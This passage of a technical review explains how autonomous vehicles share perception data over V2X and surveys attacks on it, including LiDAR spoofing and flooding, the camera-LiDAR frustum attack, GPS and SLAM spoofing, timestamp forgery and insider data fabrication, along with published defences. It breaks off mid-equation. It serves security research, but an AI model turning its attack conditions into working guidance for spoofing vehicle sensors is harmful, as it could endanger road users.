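# Attacks on shared sensing among autonomous vehicles, and how testbeds measure attacks and defences

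## How networked vehicles sense together

Collaborative perception means detecting and locating road objects from the pooled data of several agents. An agent is any vehicle or roadside unit that senses the scene and shares data. Agents share data over V2X ("vehicle-to-everything") radio, which links vehicles to one another and to roadside equipment. They do this mainly to overcome occlusion. A laser scanner or camera cannot measure what is behind a parked lorry, however good the vehicle's software is. However, sharing also means that wrong data from one agent, caused by a fault or an attack, can end up in the data every other agent uses to perceive the road.

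*OPV2V* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2021), a simulated dataset for vehicle-to-vehicle perception, gives a typical case. The ego vehicle (the vehicle from whose point of view the system is described) is about to turn left at a T-junction, but vehicles parked along the roadside hide the oncoming cars from its sensors. *A Multi-Agent Security Testbed for the Analysis of Attacks and Defenses* (Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues, 2024) places simulated roadside sensors 15 m above the street and tilts them 30 degrees downward. A sensor on a pole at that height could see over the parked vehicles, measure an oncoming car and send its position and speed to the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle could then wait for a car that its own sensors have not detected. However, it could not check the message, because its own sensor data would look the same if the car did not exist.

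### From sensor returns to tracks

Most work on collaborative perception uses LiDAR, a scanner that sends out laser pulses and times the echoes. Each echo gives one point in space, and one sweep gives a point cloud. *V2V4Real* (2023) is a dataset recorded on real roads by two cars with LiDAR. Their scanners make ten sweeps and deliver 1.2 million points per second, with a range of 200 m and an accuracy of about 3 cm. The points spread out with distance, so the number that land on a car falls steeply the farther away it is. Adding the second car's points keeps the count high even for objects 100 m away.

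A camera records colour and texture at fine angular resolution, which helps distinguish a cyclist from a signpost, but a single image does not directly measure distance. Radar measures distance and, from the frequency shift of the echo, the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. It works better in fog and rain than LiDAR and cameras do, but its angular resolution is much coarser.

A detector is a neural network that turns sensor data into a list of boxes. PointPillars, a common design for LiDAR, divides the ground into a grid of narrow columns and condenses the points in each column into a short list of numbers. This produces a feature map, a top-down grid of numbers that describes the scene before any objects are identified. Further layers use the feature map to predict boxes, each with a centre, a length, width and height, a heading and a confidence score. Since the network usually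 predicts several overlapping boxes for one car, a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the box with the highest score and deletes the rest.

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with the true ones. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU): the overlap of two boxes divided by their combined area or volume, from 0 to 1. If the box for a 4.5 m car lies 1 m too far forward and is otherwise perfect, the overlap covers 3.5 m of a combined 5.5 m, and the IoU is 0.64. That counts as a hit at the common threshold of 0.5 and as a failure at the stricter threshold of 0.7. From the hits follow two ratios:

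$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Here TP is the number of reported objects that match a real one, FP the number that match nothing, and FN the number of real objects without a match. If a list of twelve reported objects includes matches for nine of ten real cars, precision is 9/12 = 0.75 and recall is 9/10 = 0.9. Matching can also use distance instead of IoU, as in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025), which sets a limit of 2 m. Average precision (AP), the main metric in most benchmarks, is the precision averaged over all levels of recall, which are obtained by lowering the confidence a box needs to count.

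Boxes from a single sweep have no history. A tracker links them over time into tracks, where a track holds an object's estimated position, size and velocity. Each cycle begins with a prediction of where every tracked object should be by now. The tracker then assigns the new boxes to the predictions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, usually with at most one box per track. A box left over starts a new track. A track left over counts as missed in that frame, and after enough misses the tracker drops it. For each matched pair, a Kalman filter blends prediction and measurement according to how uncertain each is. In one dimension:

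$$\hat{x} = x_{\text{pred}} + K\,(z - x_{\text{pred}}), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P+R}$$

where $z$ is the measured position, $P$ the variance of the prediction and $R$ the variance of the measurement. Suppose the prediction is 20.0 m with variance 1.0 m², and the new box lies at 20.6 m with variance 0.5 m². Then $K$ is 2/3, the new estimate is 20.4 m, and its variance shrinks to 0.33 m².

Tracking removes much of the ordinary noise, because a lasting track requires repeated matches and a false detection that appears in only one sweep has none. It is much less effective against deliberate fakes because, as Hallyburton and Pajic stress, an attacker who moves a false object in a physically plausible way gets it past the filter.

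### Raw data, feature maps or boxes

An agent can share its data at any of these stages. In early fusion, it sends raw sensor data, and the ego vehicle runs its own detector on the combined point cloud. In intermediate fusion, it sends its feature map, and a network in the ego vehicle merges the maps before predicting boxes. In late fusion, it sends finished boxes or tracks. *V2V4Real* compares all three on the same recordings of two cars, with no transmission delay and with a 100 ms delay. The AP figures are percentages at IoU 0.5, and CoBEVT is the highest-scoring of the benchmark's five intermediate methods.

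| | What the other car sends | MB per frame | AP, no delay | AP, 100 ms delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | nothing | 0 | 39.8 | 39.8 |
| Late fusion | boxes | 0.003 | 55.0 | 50.2 |
| Early fusion | raw points | 0.96 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
| Intermediate fusion (CoBEVT) | feature map, compressed 32-fold | 0.20 | 66.5 | 58.6 |

Sharing helps most at long range. Between 50 and 100 m, the ego vehicle alone reaches an AP of 4.8, and late fusion reaches 36.2. Late fusion looks much weaker at IoU 0.7, however, where its overall AP is 26.7 against 22.0 without sharing, and the delay reduces it to 22.4. A car at 50 km/h covers 1.4 m in 100 ms, which lowers the IoU of an otherwise perfect 4.5 m box to 0.53. Within 30 m of the ego vehicle, late fusion does worse than no sharing even without the delay, with an AP of 36.8 against 42.6. Presumably, slightly misplaced boxes from the other car displace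 good ones from the ego vehicle's own detector. These losses occur without an attacker, in recordings from two working cars with ordinary clocks and positioning.

Early fusion keeps all the sensor data. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 400 publications, treats it as close to an upper bound on performance, provided that synchronisation and calibration are near perfect and bandwidth is generous. Real roads do not meet those conditions, and points from a badly aligned sender make the same car appear twice. That may explain the ranking in the table, but probably not fully, because Xu and colleagues also found intermediate fusion slightly ahead in simulation (0.908 against 0.891 with PointPillars). *V2X-Seq* (2023), which pairs a vehicle with roadside sensors, found early fusion ahead of intermediate when it scored tracking instead of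 detection. Adding roadside points that were 200 ms old raised the tracking score for vehicles from 39.31% to 51.27%. The ranking of early and intermediate fusion therefore depends on the data and the task, but both outperform a lone vehicle in all of these results.

Limited bandwidth makes early fusion impractical. A car sending ten sweeps a second, at 0.96 MB each, needs about 77 Mbit/s. *The Role of Collective Perception and 5G NR-V2X Sidelink in Road Safety* (Todisco, Andreani and colleagues, 2026) gives a data rate of 3 to 27 Mbit/s for IEEE 802.11p, the radio standard on which Europe's V2X system builds, and all vehicles within range share that capacity. Its successor, 802.11bd, peaks at 200 Mbit/s, which is less than three such cars would need.

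Intermediate fusion saves bandwidth only when the feature maps are compressed. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *LR-V2X*, give message sizes for DAIR-V2X, another real dataset of vehicle and roadside recordings: about 1.0 MB for raw points, 8 MB for an uncompressed feature map and at most 5.4 KB for boxes. Yazgan, Mueller and Zoellner (2026), in *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement*, send a coarse version of the whole map plus fine patches where the extra detail should help detection most. This shrinks messages from 6.3 MB to under 2 KB per agent, with an AP at IoU 0.7 of 0.604, against 0.580 for the full map. At that size, intermediate and late fusion hardly differ in bandwidth, but they still differ in compatibility. Intermediate fusion assumes that all agents run the same feature extractor, and performance can drop sharply where they do not, according to *SimBEV2X* (2026). Late fusion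 avoids this problem because boxes work between any two makes of car.

The level of fusion also determines what the receiver must trust. With early fusion, it must trust that the points are real measurements, but it interprets them itself and can check their geometry, for instance whether a supposed car casts the shadow in the point cloud that a solid object would. With intermediate fusion, it must trust that the sender's network computed the feature map from real data, and a simple rule can check almost nothing because the numbers have little meaning outside the network. With late fusion, it must trust the sender's detections without seeing the data behind them, but each box gives a location where other agents can confirm or contradict the detection.

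At every level, the receiver also relies on the sender's position and clock being correct. A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but it does not verify any of these assumptions. Even when every agent works properly, late fusion cannot recover an object that every local detector missed, as Hu and colleagues note.

### Merging tracks at a fusion centre

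In late fusion, each vehicle can merge the tracks it receives, or a fusion centre, typically a server near the road, can merge all agents' tracks and send back the result. Hallyburton and colleagues built a fusion centre for MAST, their simulated testbed at Duke University. Their fusion centre follows fairly standard steps.

Messages arrive late and out of order, so the centre first aligns them. It keeps a queue for each agent, waits a set time for late messages, and takes from every queue the tracks closest to one common timestamp. It then converts their coordinates from each agent's frame into a shared map frame, using the position and heading that the agent reports. A heading error of one degree shifts the calculated position of an object 50 m away by almost 0.9 m. *When Autonomous Vehicle Meets V2X Cooperative Perception* (2025) shows collision cases that it attributes to late messages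 and to wrong positions or headings.

Next the centre has to work out which tracks describe the same object. MAST groups tracks from different agents by position, using a simplified form of DBSCAN, an algorithm that clusters points that lie within a set distance of each other. If that distance is too small, a car with two slightly different tracks is counted as two cars, and if it is too large, a pedestrian and the car beside them are counted as one object.

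Then comes the merging itself. The obvious method is to treat the tracks in a cluster as independent measurements and weight each by its certainty. But a track carries its own past with it, and if the centre has sent earlier results back to the agents, their tracks may also contain some of each other's data. Counting the same information twice makes the result overconfident. Covariance intersection avoids this without needing to know how strongly the tracks depend on one another. For two estimates $x_1$ and $x_2$ with covariance matrices $P_1$ and $P_2$ (the counterpart of variance in several dimensions), the fused estimate $x$ and its covariance $P$ are

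$$P^{-1} = \omega P_1^{-1} + (1-\omega) P_2^{-1}, \qquad x = P\left(\omega P_1^{-1} x_1 + (1-\omega) P_2^{-1} x_2\right)$$

with a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1 that makes $P$ as small as possible, for example by minimising the sum of its variances.

Suppose a vehicle and a roadside sensor both track one car. The vehicle estimates the car's position as (20.0, 5.0) m, with variances of 1 m² along the first axis and 4 m² along the second. The roadside sensor estimates it as (21.0, 6.0) m, with variances of 4 m² and 1 m². By symmetry, the best $\omega$ is 1/2. The inverse variance on each axis is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, so each variance is 1.6 m², and the fused position is (20.2, 5.8) m. The method that assumes independence gives the same position but a variance of only 0.8 m² on each axis. Avoiding that assumption leaves the variance along the first axis larger than the vehicle's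 own 1 m², although the sum over both axes falls from 5 to 3.2 m².

The weights depend on the uncertainties that agents report about themselves. If the roadside sensor in the example reported variances of 0.04 and 0.01 m², the best $\omega$ would be 0, and the fused position would be exactly the roadside sensor's, (21.0, 6.0) m. Covariance intersection protects against double counting but not against a wrong report with a small stated error.

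The merged positions are not yet linked from frame to frame, so the centre runs them through its own tracker, treating them as new detections. This step, which Hallyburton and colleagues call group tracking, gives each object a lasting label and a score for how likely it is to exist. The centre then sends the pooled list to the agents. In their design, a vehicle uses only its own sensors for obstacle avoidance and lane centring, and uses the pooled list for path planning and wider awareness. This limits the harm bad data can do, but it also means that obstacle avoidance can't respond to the car behind the parked vehicles at the T-junction, which appears only in the pooled list.

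### When an agent reports nothing

Suppose the roadside sensor reports an oncoming car and the ego vehicle does not. The car may be out of the ego vehicle's sight, the ego vehicle's detector may have failed, or the car may not exist. The missing report alone is not enough to distinguish these cases.

To tell these cases apart, the fusion centre needs each agent's field of view, which is the region the agent can see at a given moment, allowing for occlusions. Earlier work often used a fixed shape such as a circle, which is wrong when something like a bus blocks part of the view. Hallyburton and Pajic estimate the field of view from the LiDAR data in each frame. Their algorithm projects the points onto the ground, takes the farthest return at each angle as the limit of sight, and joins these limits into a polygon. If the reported car lies outside the ego vehicle's polygon, a missing report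 is expected, and the centre should not count it against the car or the ego vehicle. A missing report for a car inside the polygon is evidence that something is wrong with one of the two agents.

Representing the field of view as a flat polygon ignores height. If a laser beam passes over a low car and hits a wall behind it, the method counts the ground between them as visible, even though the car could hide a small child standing there. The estimate also comes from the agent that the centre may want to check, and Hallyburton and Pajic assume that positions and fields of view reach the centre uncorrupted. A bigger difficulty is that pooling helps most where fields of view do not overlap, and agents cannot check one another there.

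The literature uses "false positive" for two different errors. One is a perception error, in which the system reports an object that is not there. This is more clearly called a false object, and failing to report an object that is there is called a missed object. Precision and recall measure these errors. An attacker who injects false objects lowers precision, one who removes real objects lowers recall, and one who shifts objects far enough lowers both, because each shifted object creates a false object at the reported position and a missed object at the real one.

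The other kind of false positive comes from a defence, a mechanism that flags suspicious data. A defence's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean cases it wrongly flags. A false alarm can cause a perception error. If a defence wrongly flags the roadside sensor at the T-junction and discards its data, the oncoming car becomes a missed object even though there was no attack. The false-alarm rate alone does not measure this harm, which depends on which objects the discarded data contained.

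### What vehicles share today

Most vehicles on the road share no data, and the rest mainly share data about themselves. Todisco and colleagues count more than 2 million vehicles sold in Europe with the ITS-G5 radio, which builds on 802.11p, but describe deployment there as still in its infancy. *Performance Evaluation of V2X Communication Using Large-Scale Traffic Data* (2026) likewise finds even basic status messages in only a small number of production vehicles. These "Day 1" services broadcast a vehicle's own position, speed and heading, along with warnings of events such as roadworks. "Day 2" services would add the objects a vehicle perceives, which amounts to late fusion. The European standards body ETSI has defined a message for this, sent every 100 ms to 1 s, and Todisco and colleagues assume 13 bytes per object in its basic form. ETSI is now substantially revising the rules for which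 objects to include, partly because vehicles in dense traffic would all report the same ones. China has several pilot projects, and comparable initiatives are under way in the United States. Research on sharing perceived objects is often still at the proof-of-concept stage. *Beyond Line of Sight* (2026), for example, tests the idea at a roundabout with virtual agents that exchange messages modelled on ETSI's. Sharing feature maps or raw points between vehicles is still confined to research. One of the more realistic efforts is V2X-ReaLO, which *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) describes as a real-world dataset for testing all three levels of fusion in real time. It consists of recordings from two connected vehicles and two roadside units.

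## How false data gets in: spoofed sensors and compromised vehicles

An attacker may want the ego vehicle at the T-junction to wait for a car that does not exist, or to pull out in front of a real one. The attacker can tamper with the light, radio waves or sound reaching a sensor, with an agent's software, or with the radio network between agents. Each of these three routes gives the attacker different knowledge and a different degree of control.

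### Sensor, software, network

Attacking the physical channel requires no access to any computer. The attacker stands by the road, or drives nearby, and sends signals that the sensor cannot distinguish from real ones. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) assumes an attacker who can add up to 200 points to a LiDAR sweep but cannot touch the camera. This attacker does not know how the vehicle's detection software works, but knows roughly where the other cars are from watching the same road. According to *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), LiDAR spoofing is hard to keep up against a moving target because it takes precise aim, tight synchronisation with the scan and continuous interaction with the sensor.

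Malicious software inside an agent avoids the aiming problem. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* describes a trojan on the LiDAR that an attacker activates remotely with a modulated signal. In *Securing Autonomous Vehicles Under Partial-Information Attacks*, Hallyburton and Pajic consider an attacker who can access only the LiDAR's data stream. The attacker can change the distance of any point, delete it, or add and drop whole packets, but the LiDAR's data format prevents changes to a point's direction. The attacker needs no prior knowledge of the scene, since the stream shows the surroundings, and the malicious code can wait for a suitable moment. An attack further along the processing chain is even easier, because once the detector has run, the attacker can edit the list of boxes directly.

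An attacker without credentials can listen to the V2X network, jam the channel, or replay recorded messages. Agents generally sign their safety broadcasts but do not encrypt them, because every nearby vehicle has to read them. An eavesdropper can therefore learn where the agents are and what they report. An attacker with valid credentials can send any list of objects without needing a sensor.

### What a signature proves

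V2X security relies on public-key cryptography. An authority issues each approved device a certificate, which ties a public key to a set of permissions, such as the right to send messages as a roadside unit. The device signs its messages with the matching private key. A receiver checks the authority's signature on the certificate, the device's signature on the message, and the time stamp. If all three checks pass, the holder of an approved key recently signed exactly this content. An outsider therefore cannot pose as a roadside unit, alter a reported position in transit or replay old messages as new.

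None of these checks compares a message with what is actually on the road. The roadside sensor at the T-junction scans, detects, tracks and writes its message before signing it, so anything an attacker falsifies during those steps goes out with a valid signature. Hallyburton and Pajic built their trust estimator, MATE, for this case. They assume an insider attacker who controls an agent with valid keys. In their model, any agent can be compromised, including the ego vehicle, but the fusion centre cannot.

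An authority can revoke a misbehaving agent's certificate, but somebody has to identify the agent first, and a signature doesn't show whether its sender is misbehaving. V2X designs typically give a vehicle several short-lived certificates so that nobody can track it by its key, but an insider who manages to use more than one at a time could pose as several vehicles.

### False objects that move like real ones

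Hallyburton and Pajic classify attacks by what they change in a single frame and how that change develops across frames. Within a frame, the attacker can add a false object, remove or shift a real one, or make the agent report a false position for itself. A false position shifts every object the agent reports. If a roadside sensor reports itself 3 m too far east, every car it has detected also appears 3 m too far east on the shared map. Their taxonomy includes false positions, but their experiments attack only the detections.

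The change can stay static over time, such as a false car that seems to have broken down in the lane. It can also follow a random walk, in which each new position is the last one plus a random step, or a planned trajectory, with speeds and turns that a real car could manage. A planned trajectory is the most dangerous of the three because the attacker can aim the false car at the ego vehicle's path and the tracker is least likely to reject it.

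Trackers usually refuse to match a box to a track if the two are too far apart. In one dimension, and with the symbols of the Kalman filter above, the condition is

$$\frac{(z - x_{\text{pred}})^2}{P + R} \le g^2$$

where $g$ is often around 3. With the earlier values of $P$ = 1.0 m² and $R$ = 0.5 m², the limit is 3.7 m. A false box 2 m from the predicted position updates the track. A box 6 m away doesn't. It starts a new track, and if it jumps again in the next frame, that track finds no match either and soon disappears. To imitate a car approaching at 50 km/h, the attacker has to move the false box forward by about 1.4 m in every sweep.

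Sustaining a spoof across frames is harder than fooling a detector once. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) highlight that many attacks need this continuity but few demonstrate it. If a spoof works in 90% of frames, and each frame is independent, it has only about a 35% chance of working for ten frames in a row. Removing an object is especially hard because a tracker retains the object's track through a few missed detections.

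However, the same tolerance helps an attacker who adds objects, because the tracker also carries a false track across gaps. Attackers can exploit motion prediction too. Zhang and colleagues describe a false car placed at medium range, where spoofing is more feasible than directly in front of the victim. The false car moves so that the victim's software predicts it will cross the victim's path, and the victim brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision.

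### Independent and coordinated attackers

If two compromised cars independently report false vehicles, the fusion centre receives two objects in different places, each reported by one agent and contradicted by any other agent that can see that place. If the attackers agree on a position, speed and time, their tracks fall into one cluster and the false vehicle is reported by two agents, the same number as for many real vehicles. Insiders can coordinate easily because the system already gives them a common map frame and common timestamps.

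To hide a real object, attackers need to control every agent that can see it, because any other agent that sees it will still report it. They can also choose an object that only one agent sees, like the oncoming car at the T-junction, where a single insider is enough to hide a car or invent one. Coordination between attackers therefore matters most where fields of view overlap, and the experiments with MAST measure how much it adds to an attack.

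### Shining lasers at a LiDAR

These attacks require someone to produce the false data. An insider with access to a vehicle's software can do this mostly by programming, but whether an attacker at the roadside can do it depends on the sensor.

A LiDAR calculates distance as $d = ct/2$, where $t$ is the time between pulse and echo and $c$ is the speed of light, so an error of one nanosecond moves a point by 15 cm. Light from another laser that arrives at the right moment creates a point at a false distance, and enough of this light masks the real echo. The first such attack, in 2015, relayed the scanner's own pulses back to it and could only place objects farther away than the attacker. Later attackers synchronised their lasers with the scan. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, raised the number of points an attacker can place from about 200 to more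 than 6,000.

They also tested nine LiDAR models, whereas earlier studies had used only the VLP-16. Of the nine, the VLP-16 was the only one on which an attacker could inject a chosen pattern. Injecting false objects this way requires synchronising with the scanner's pulses, which is practically impossible on the many newer scanners that randomise their pulse timing. Hiding real objects does not require synchronisation, and it worked on newer sensors too. By flooding the receiver with pulses, Sato and colleagues could remove the points from an area of 10 by 10 m, enough to hide five cars.

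Some newer sensors also use pulse fingerprinting, in which they send pulses in pairs with a varying interval and accept only echoes with the matching interval. Manufacturers introduced this to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, but it also blocks much of the flooding attack. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues developed a version of the attack that gets past fingerprinting and tested both versions on a private road (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025). A car with a LiDAR on its roof approached a pedestrian at up to 60 km/h while a roadside device tracked the sensor from up to 110 m away. The table gives the share of cases in which the detector missed the pedestrian at 60 km/h, with an attack and without one. In these tests, the AT128 uses fingerprinting and the Livox Horizon does not.

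| Distance to pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | AT128, no attack | AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

In the Livox tests, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 m without the attack, but almost never beyond 20 m with it. Speed made no clear difference, so aiming at a moving car is no longer the obstacle it was in earlier work, where the fastest target moved at 5 km/h.

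The AT128 results are much harder to interpret. Between 20 and 30 m, the attack was counted as successful in 50% of cases, but the detector missed the pedestrian in 51% of cases without it. In the last 10 m, the detector did better under attack than without it, presumably by chance. At 60 km/h, a car covers 10 m in 0.6 s, and there were four runs at each speed, so each figure may rest on only a few dozen sweeps. The test does show that the attack hid the pedestrian beyond 40 m, where the detector normally works fairly well. The car must then react within the remaining distance, and Sato and colleagues allow 20 m of that for braking alone.

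No driving software controlled the car in these runs. For a closed-loop test, Sato and colleagues used a small vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The vehicle stopped 7 m short of an inflatable mock car when there was no attack, but under attack it drove into the mock car at no more than 5 km/h. In a separate test at up to 15 km/h, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there as long as the attack lasted. Both tests used an older LiDAR with a predictable scan and a simple detector that works on LiDAR points alone. They show that spoofed LiDAR data can affect a vehicle's braking. The same attacks might not affect a commercial robotaxi's braking, because its operator may have unpublished countermeasures.

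Sensor makers can respond by making the fingerprint harder to match. An attacker who sends a dense enough stream of pulses will hit the right interval by chance. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a sensor that also randomises the ratio between the strengths of the two pulses. A real echo preserves this ratio because both pulses travel the same path and weaken by the same factor. In a test with a pedestrian at 40 m, 73% of measurements succeeded under attack with the fingerprint, and none did without it. When there was no attack, the success rate was 100% with or without the fingerprint.

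The result is promising, but the test was very limited. It took place indoors, with the two pulse strengths recorded in separate scans and the check applied afterwards. Stopping an attacker who relays the scanner's own pulses would need a different defence. The check may also reduce the sensor's range, which a test on a single target at 40 m does not reveal. Sato and colleagues point out that eye safety limits laser power, and that more elaborate authentication needs more of that power, leaving less for range.

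Attackers can also disturb a LiDAR without a laser. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) uses electromagnetic interference, which requires less careful aiming than a laser. It hid objects with a success rate above 80%, but the attacker had to be within 4 m of the sensor, on a car moving at less than 10 km/h. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses only mirrors, which redirect the scanner's beam so that its echoes produce points in the wrong place. Its road tests used one family of spinning LiDARs at low speed in clear, dry weather.

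### Cameras, radar and the vehicle's own position

Cameras are easier to attack than LiDARs because a printed pattern can fool them. A sticker with a computed design can make a detector miss an object or misread a sign, and a projector or an infrared light can have similar effects without leaving anything behind. These patterns are hard to design because the attacker computes them in advance, while the camera's view of them changes with distance, angle and light as the car approaches.

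Radar spoofing imitates the radar's waveform and can make the radar detect false objects, miss real ones or misplace them. Hiding a real object requires a signal strong enough to saturate the receiver, which limits the attack's range.

An attacker can falsify a vehicle's estimate of its own position by forging satellite signals. In a "carry-off" attack, the forged signals first match the real ones and then gradually overpower them, so the reported position drifts without a jump. According to Zhang and colleagues, such attacks are precise to metres rather than centimetres. They add that vehicles combine GPS with inertial sensors and LiDAR, which reduces the effect unless the attack happens when the position estimate relies mainly on GPS.

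Attackers can target LiDAR for the same purpose, so it does not always correct the error. Many vehicles locate themselves by aligning the current point cloud with a stored map, and false points distort that alignment. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) targets places where the alignment is most fragile. On real ground vehicles, it caused position errors of more than 4.2 m, which is wider than a typical lane, with all three localisation algorithms tested. Streets with many distinctive features offered some protection, but *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcame it with false points that change over time in step with the alignment process. The paper also proposes a defence that compares the LiDAR's estimate with one from inertial sensors, which laser light does not affect. In experiments, this defence detected the spoofing and reduced the drift.

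### How two sensors can agree on a false object

Combining a camera with a LiDAR can stop attacks that ignore the camera, since a false car made of LiDAR points does not appear in the image. In tests by Hallyburton and colleagues, such attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against some fusion algorithms.

They then found a way around this, which they call the frustum attack. A single image does not give distance, so a box around a car in the image corresponds to a region of space that starts at the camera and widens outwards, a shape known as a frustum. The real car could be anywhere in that region. If the attacker places false points in the same region, nearer or farther than the real car, the camera appears to confirm them because it has detected a car in that direction.

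The result depends on the fusion method. Some algorithms allow only one object per box in the image. If they match the box to the false points instead of the real car's, they report one car at the wrong distance. Other algorithms report both the real car and the false one. Hallyburton and colleagues tested eight detection systems, five of them with camera-LiDAR fusion, in more than 75 million attack scenarios, and found all eight significantly vulnerable. A random cluster of false points worked about as well as one shaped like a car. In a later demonstration, Hallyburton and Pajic started a false object in line with a real car and moved it steadily closer while keeping it inside the frustum, so that the ego vehicle appeared to be heading for a collision.

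The camera image can still contradict the spoofed LiDAR points, though, because apparent size depends on distance. Suppose the real car is 1.8 m wide and 40 m away, and the spoofed points are 20 m away. The frustum is only 0.9 m wide at 20 m, so a real car there would look twice as wide in the image. A camera detector that estimates distance from apparent size can reveal the mismatch. Hallyburton and Pajic tracked objects separately with such a detector and with LiDAR, then merged the tracks, which reduced the number of false tracks from the frustum attack. A simpler check that kept a separate score for each sensor remained vulnerable.

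A laser probably can no longer carry out the frustum attack on current sensors, because the attacker has to place points at a chosen distance and random pulse timing prevents that. Malicious software in the LiDAR's data stream is well suited to the attack, since it can change the points' distances, though not their directions, and the attack only requires changing distances.

In *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) propose deceiving the camera with an infrared pattern and the LiDAR with false points at the same time. This attack would not need a real car in the right direction, but the two signals would have to coincide to within about 10 to 50 ms. They simulated the result by inserting pictures of pedestrians and matching clusters of points into recorded data. The simulation can show whether the false data would fool a fusion network, but not whether anyone could produce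 those signals on a road.

### Real measurements at the wrong time

Fusion also fails when every measurement is real but one sensor's data is out of date. Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this, called DejaVu, in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025). The attacker needs access to the vehicle's internal network, which the researchers consider possible through the diagnostic port, the entertainment or telematics system, software updates or the supply chain. The attacker can then disturb the shared clock, put false timestamps on genuine data, or pose as the sensor and resend old measurements as new ones.

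A delay of a single LiDAR frame, typically a tenth of a second, reduced the average precision for cars by up to 88.5%. The scoring probably explains part of this large drop. The ego vehicle moves during the delay, so even parked cars appear in the wrong place, and KITTI, one of the two datasets in the study, normally requires an IoU of 0.7 for cars, which an error of a metre is enough to miss. The network may still have detected most of the cars but put them in the wrong positions.

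More worryingly, the network favoured the LiDAR even when the camera was right. In one example, the fused result included a pedestrian who appeared in the old LiDAR scan but not in the current camera image. Tracking, by contrast, was vulnerable to camera delays. A delay of three frames reduced tracking accuracy for cars by 73%, on a measure that combines missed objects, false objects and confusion between objects. This is presumably because the tracker relies on the camera to recognise the same car from one frame to the next.

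Shahriar and colleagues also forged timestamps on a hardware testbed with automotive Ethernet, and ran the attack against Autoware in simulation, where it caused collisions and braking for no reason. Checks for unnatural sensor data do not help because the data are natural, so a defence has to verify when a measurement was made.

### What the two surveys found

Research on these attacks is uneven. Of the 48 studies in Khan and colleagues' overview, 17 target cameras, 17 target LiDAR, and only 7 target radar, although radar matters most in bad weather. The other 7 deal with multi-sensor fusion, but most of those still manipulate a single sensor. In 41 of the 48 studies, the attacker alters the raw input. Only 15 include real-world tests, and Khan and colleagues found no study of attacks that degrade a sensor over a long period, for example by corrupting its calibration.

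Zhang and colleagues report that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against a system with sensor fusion, so it is hard to say how dangerous the other 55 are. A camera may still detect a pedestrian who disappears from the LiDAR data, which could make the attack fail. But DejaVu suggests that some fusion networks would rely on the LiDAR anyway, so researchers need to test the particular system to find out whether the attack works.

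Complete driving systems also behave differently from the detectors and trackers that researchers connect for their experiments. Baidu's Apollo, for instance, may not predict the motion of an object that hardly moves. One published attack makes a parked car seem about to pull out, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it would not have this effect in Apollo.

The surveys leave a larger gap on collaborative perception. Zhang and colleagues exclude network attacks on connected vehicles, and Khan and colleagues sort the studies they review by the sensors of a single vehicle. Both describe how one vehicle's perception becomes wrong, but not what happens when it shares the resulting data with other vehicles.

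### Passing the error on

A vehicle with a spoofed sensor can mislead others without containing any malicious software. Its detector puts a box around a false car, its tracker smooths the motion and lowers its uncertainty estimate with every match, and the vehicle signs the track and sends it. The track doesn't include the evidence that might have exposed the fake, such as a missing shadow or flicker between frames. The fusion centre gives the track a high weight because its stated uncertainty is small.

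A car's false estimate of its own position spreads in much the same way. If the estimate is off by 4.2 m, the error that *SLAMSpoof* achieved, the car can place every object it reports in the neighbouring lane. The objects keep the correct distances from one another and move normally, so the list is internally consistent, and only an agent that sees some of the same objects can reveal the error. A delayed sensor causes a similar problem, since an old measurement with a new timestamp puts a moving car where it used to be.

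Sharing also extends the attacker's reach, because an error caused by aiming a laser at one sensor can spread to every vehicle that uses the pooled data, including those outside the laser's line of sight. A roadside sensor may be a particularly convenient target because it doesn't move, whereas much of the equipment that Sato and colleagues built is for finding and following a LiDAR on a moving car.

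The right response to spoofing is also less obvious than the response to an insider. Revoking the certificate of a hacked roadside unit removes the attacker from the network. But if the unit is working normally and someone is shining a laser at it, revocation removes a useful sensor, and the attacker can point the laser at the next one.

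## Falsifying the data vehicles share

What an insider attacker has to change in an agent's message, and how much damage the change can do, depends on the level of fusion. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, a different team from the one behind the survey of sensor attacks, describe the problem in a form that covers all three levels. Without an attack, the ego vehicle's list of objects in frame $i$ is

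$$y_i = g\big(f(V_i),\ f(A_i),\ f(X_i^{1}),\ \dots,\ f(X_i^{N})\big)$$

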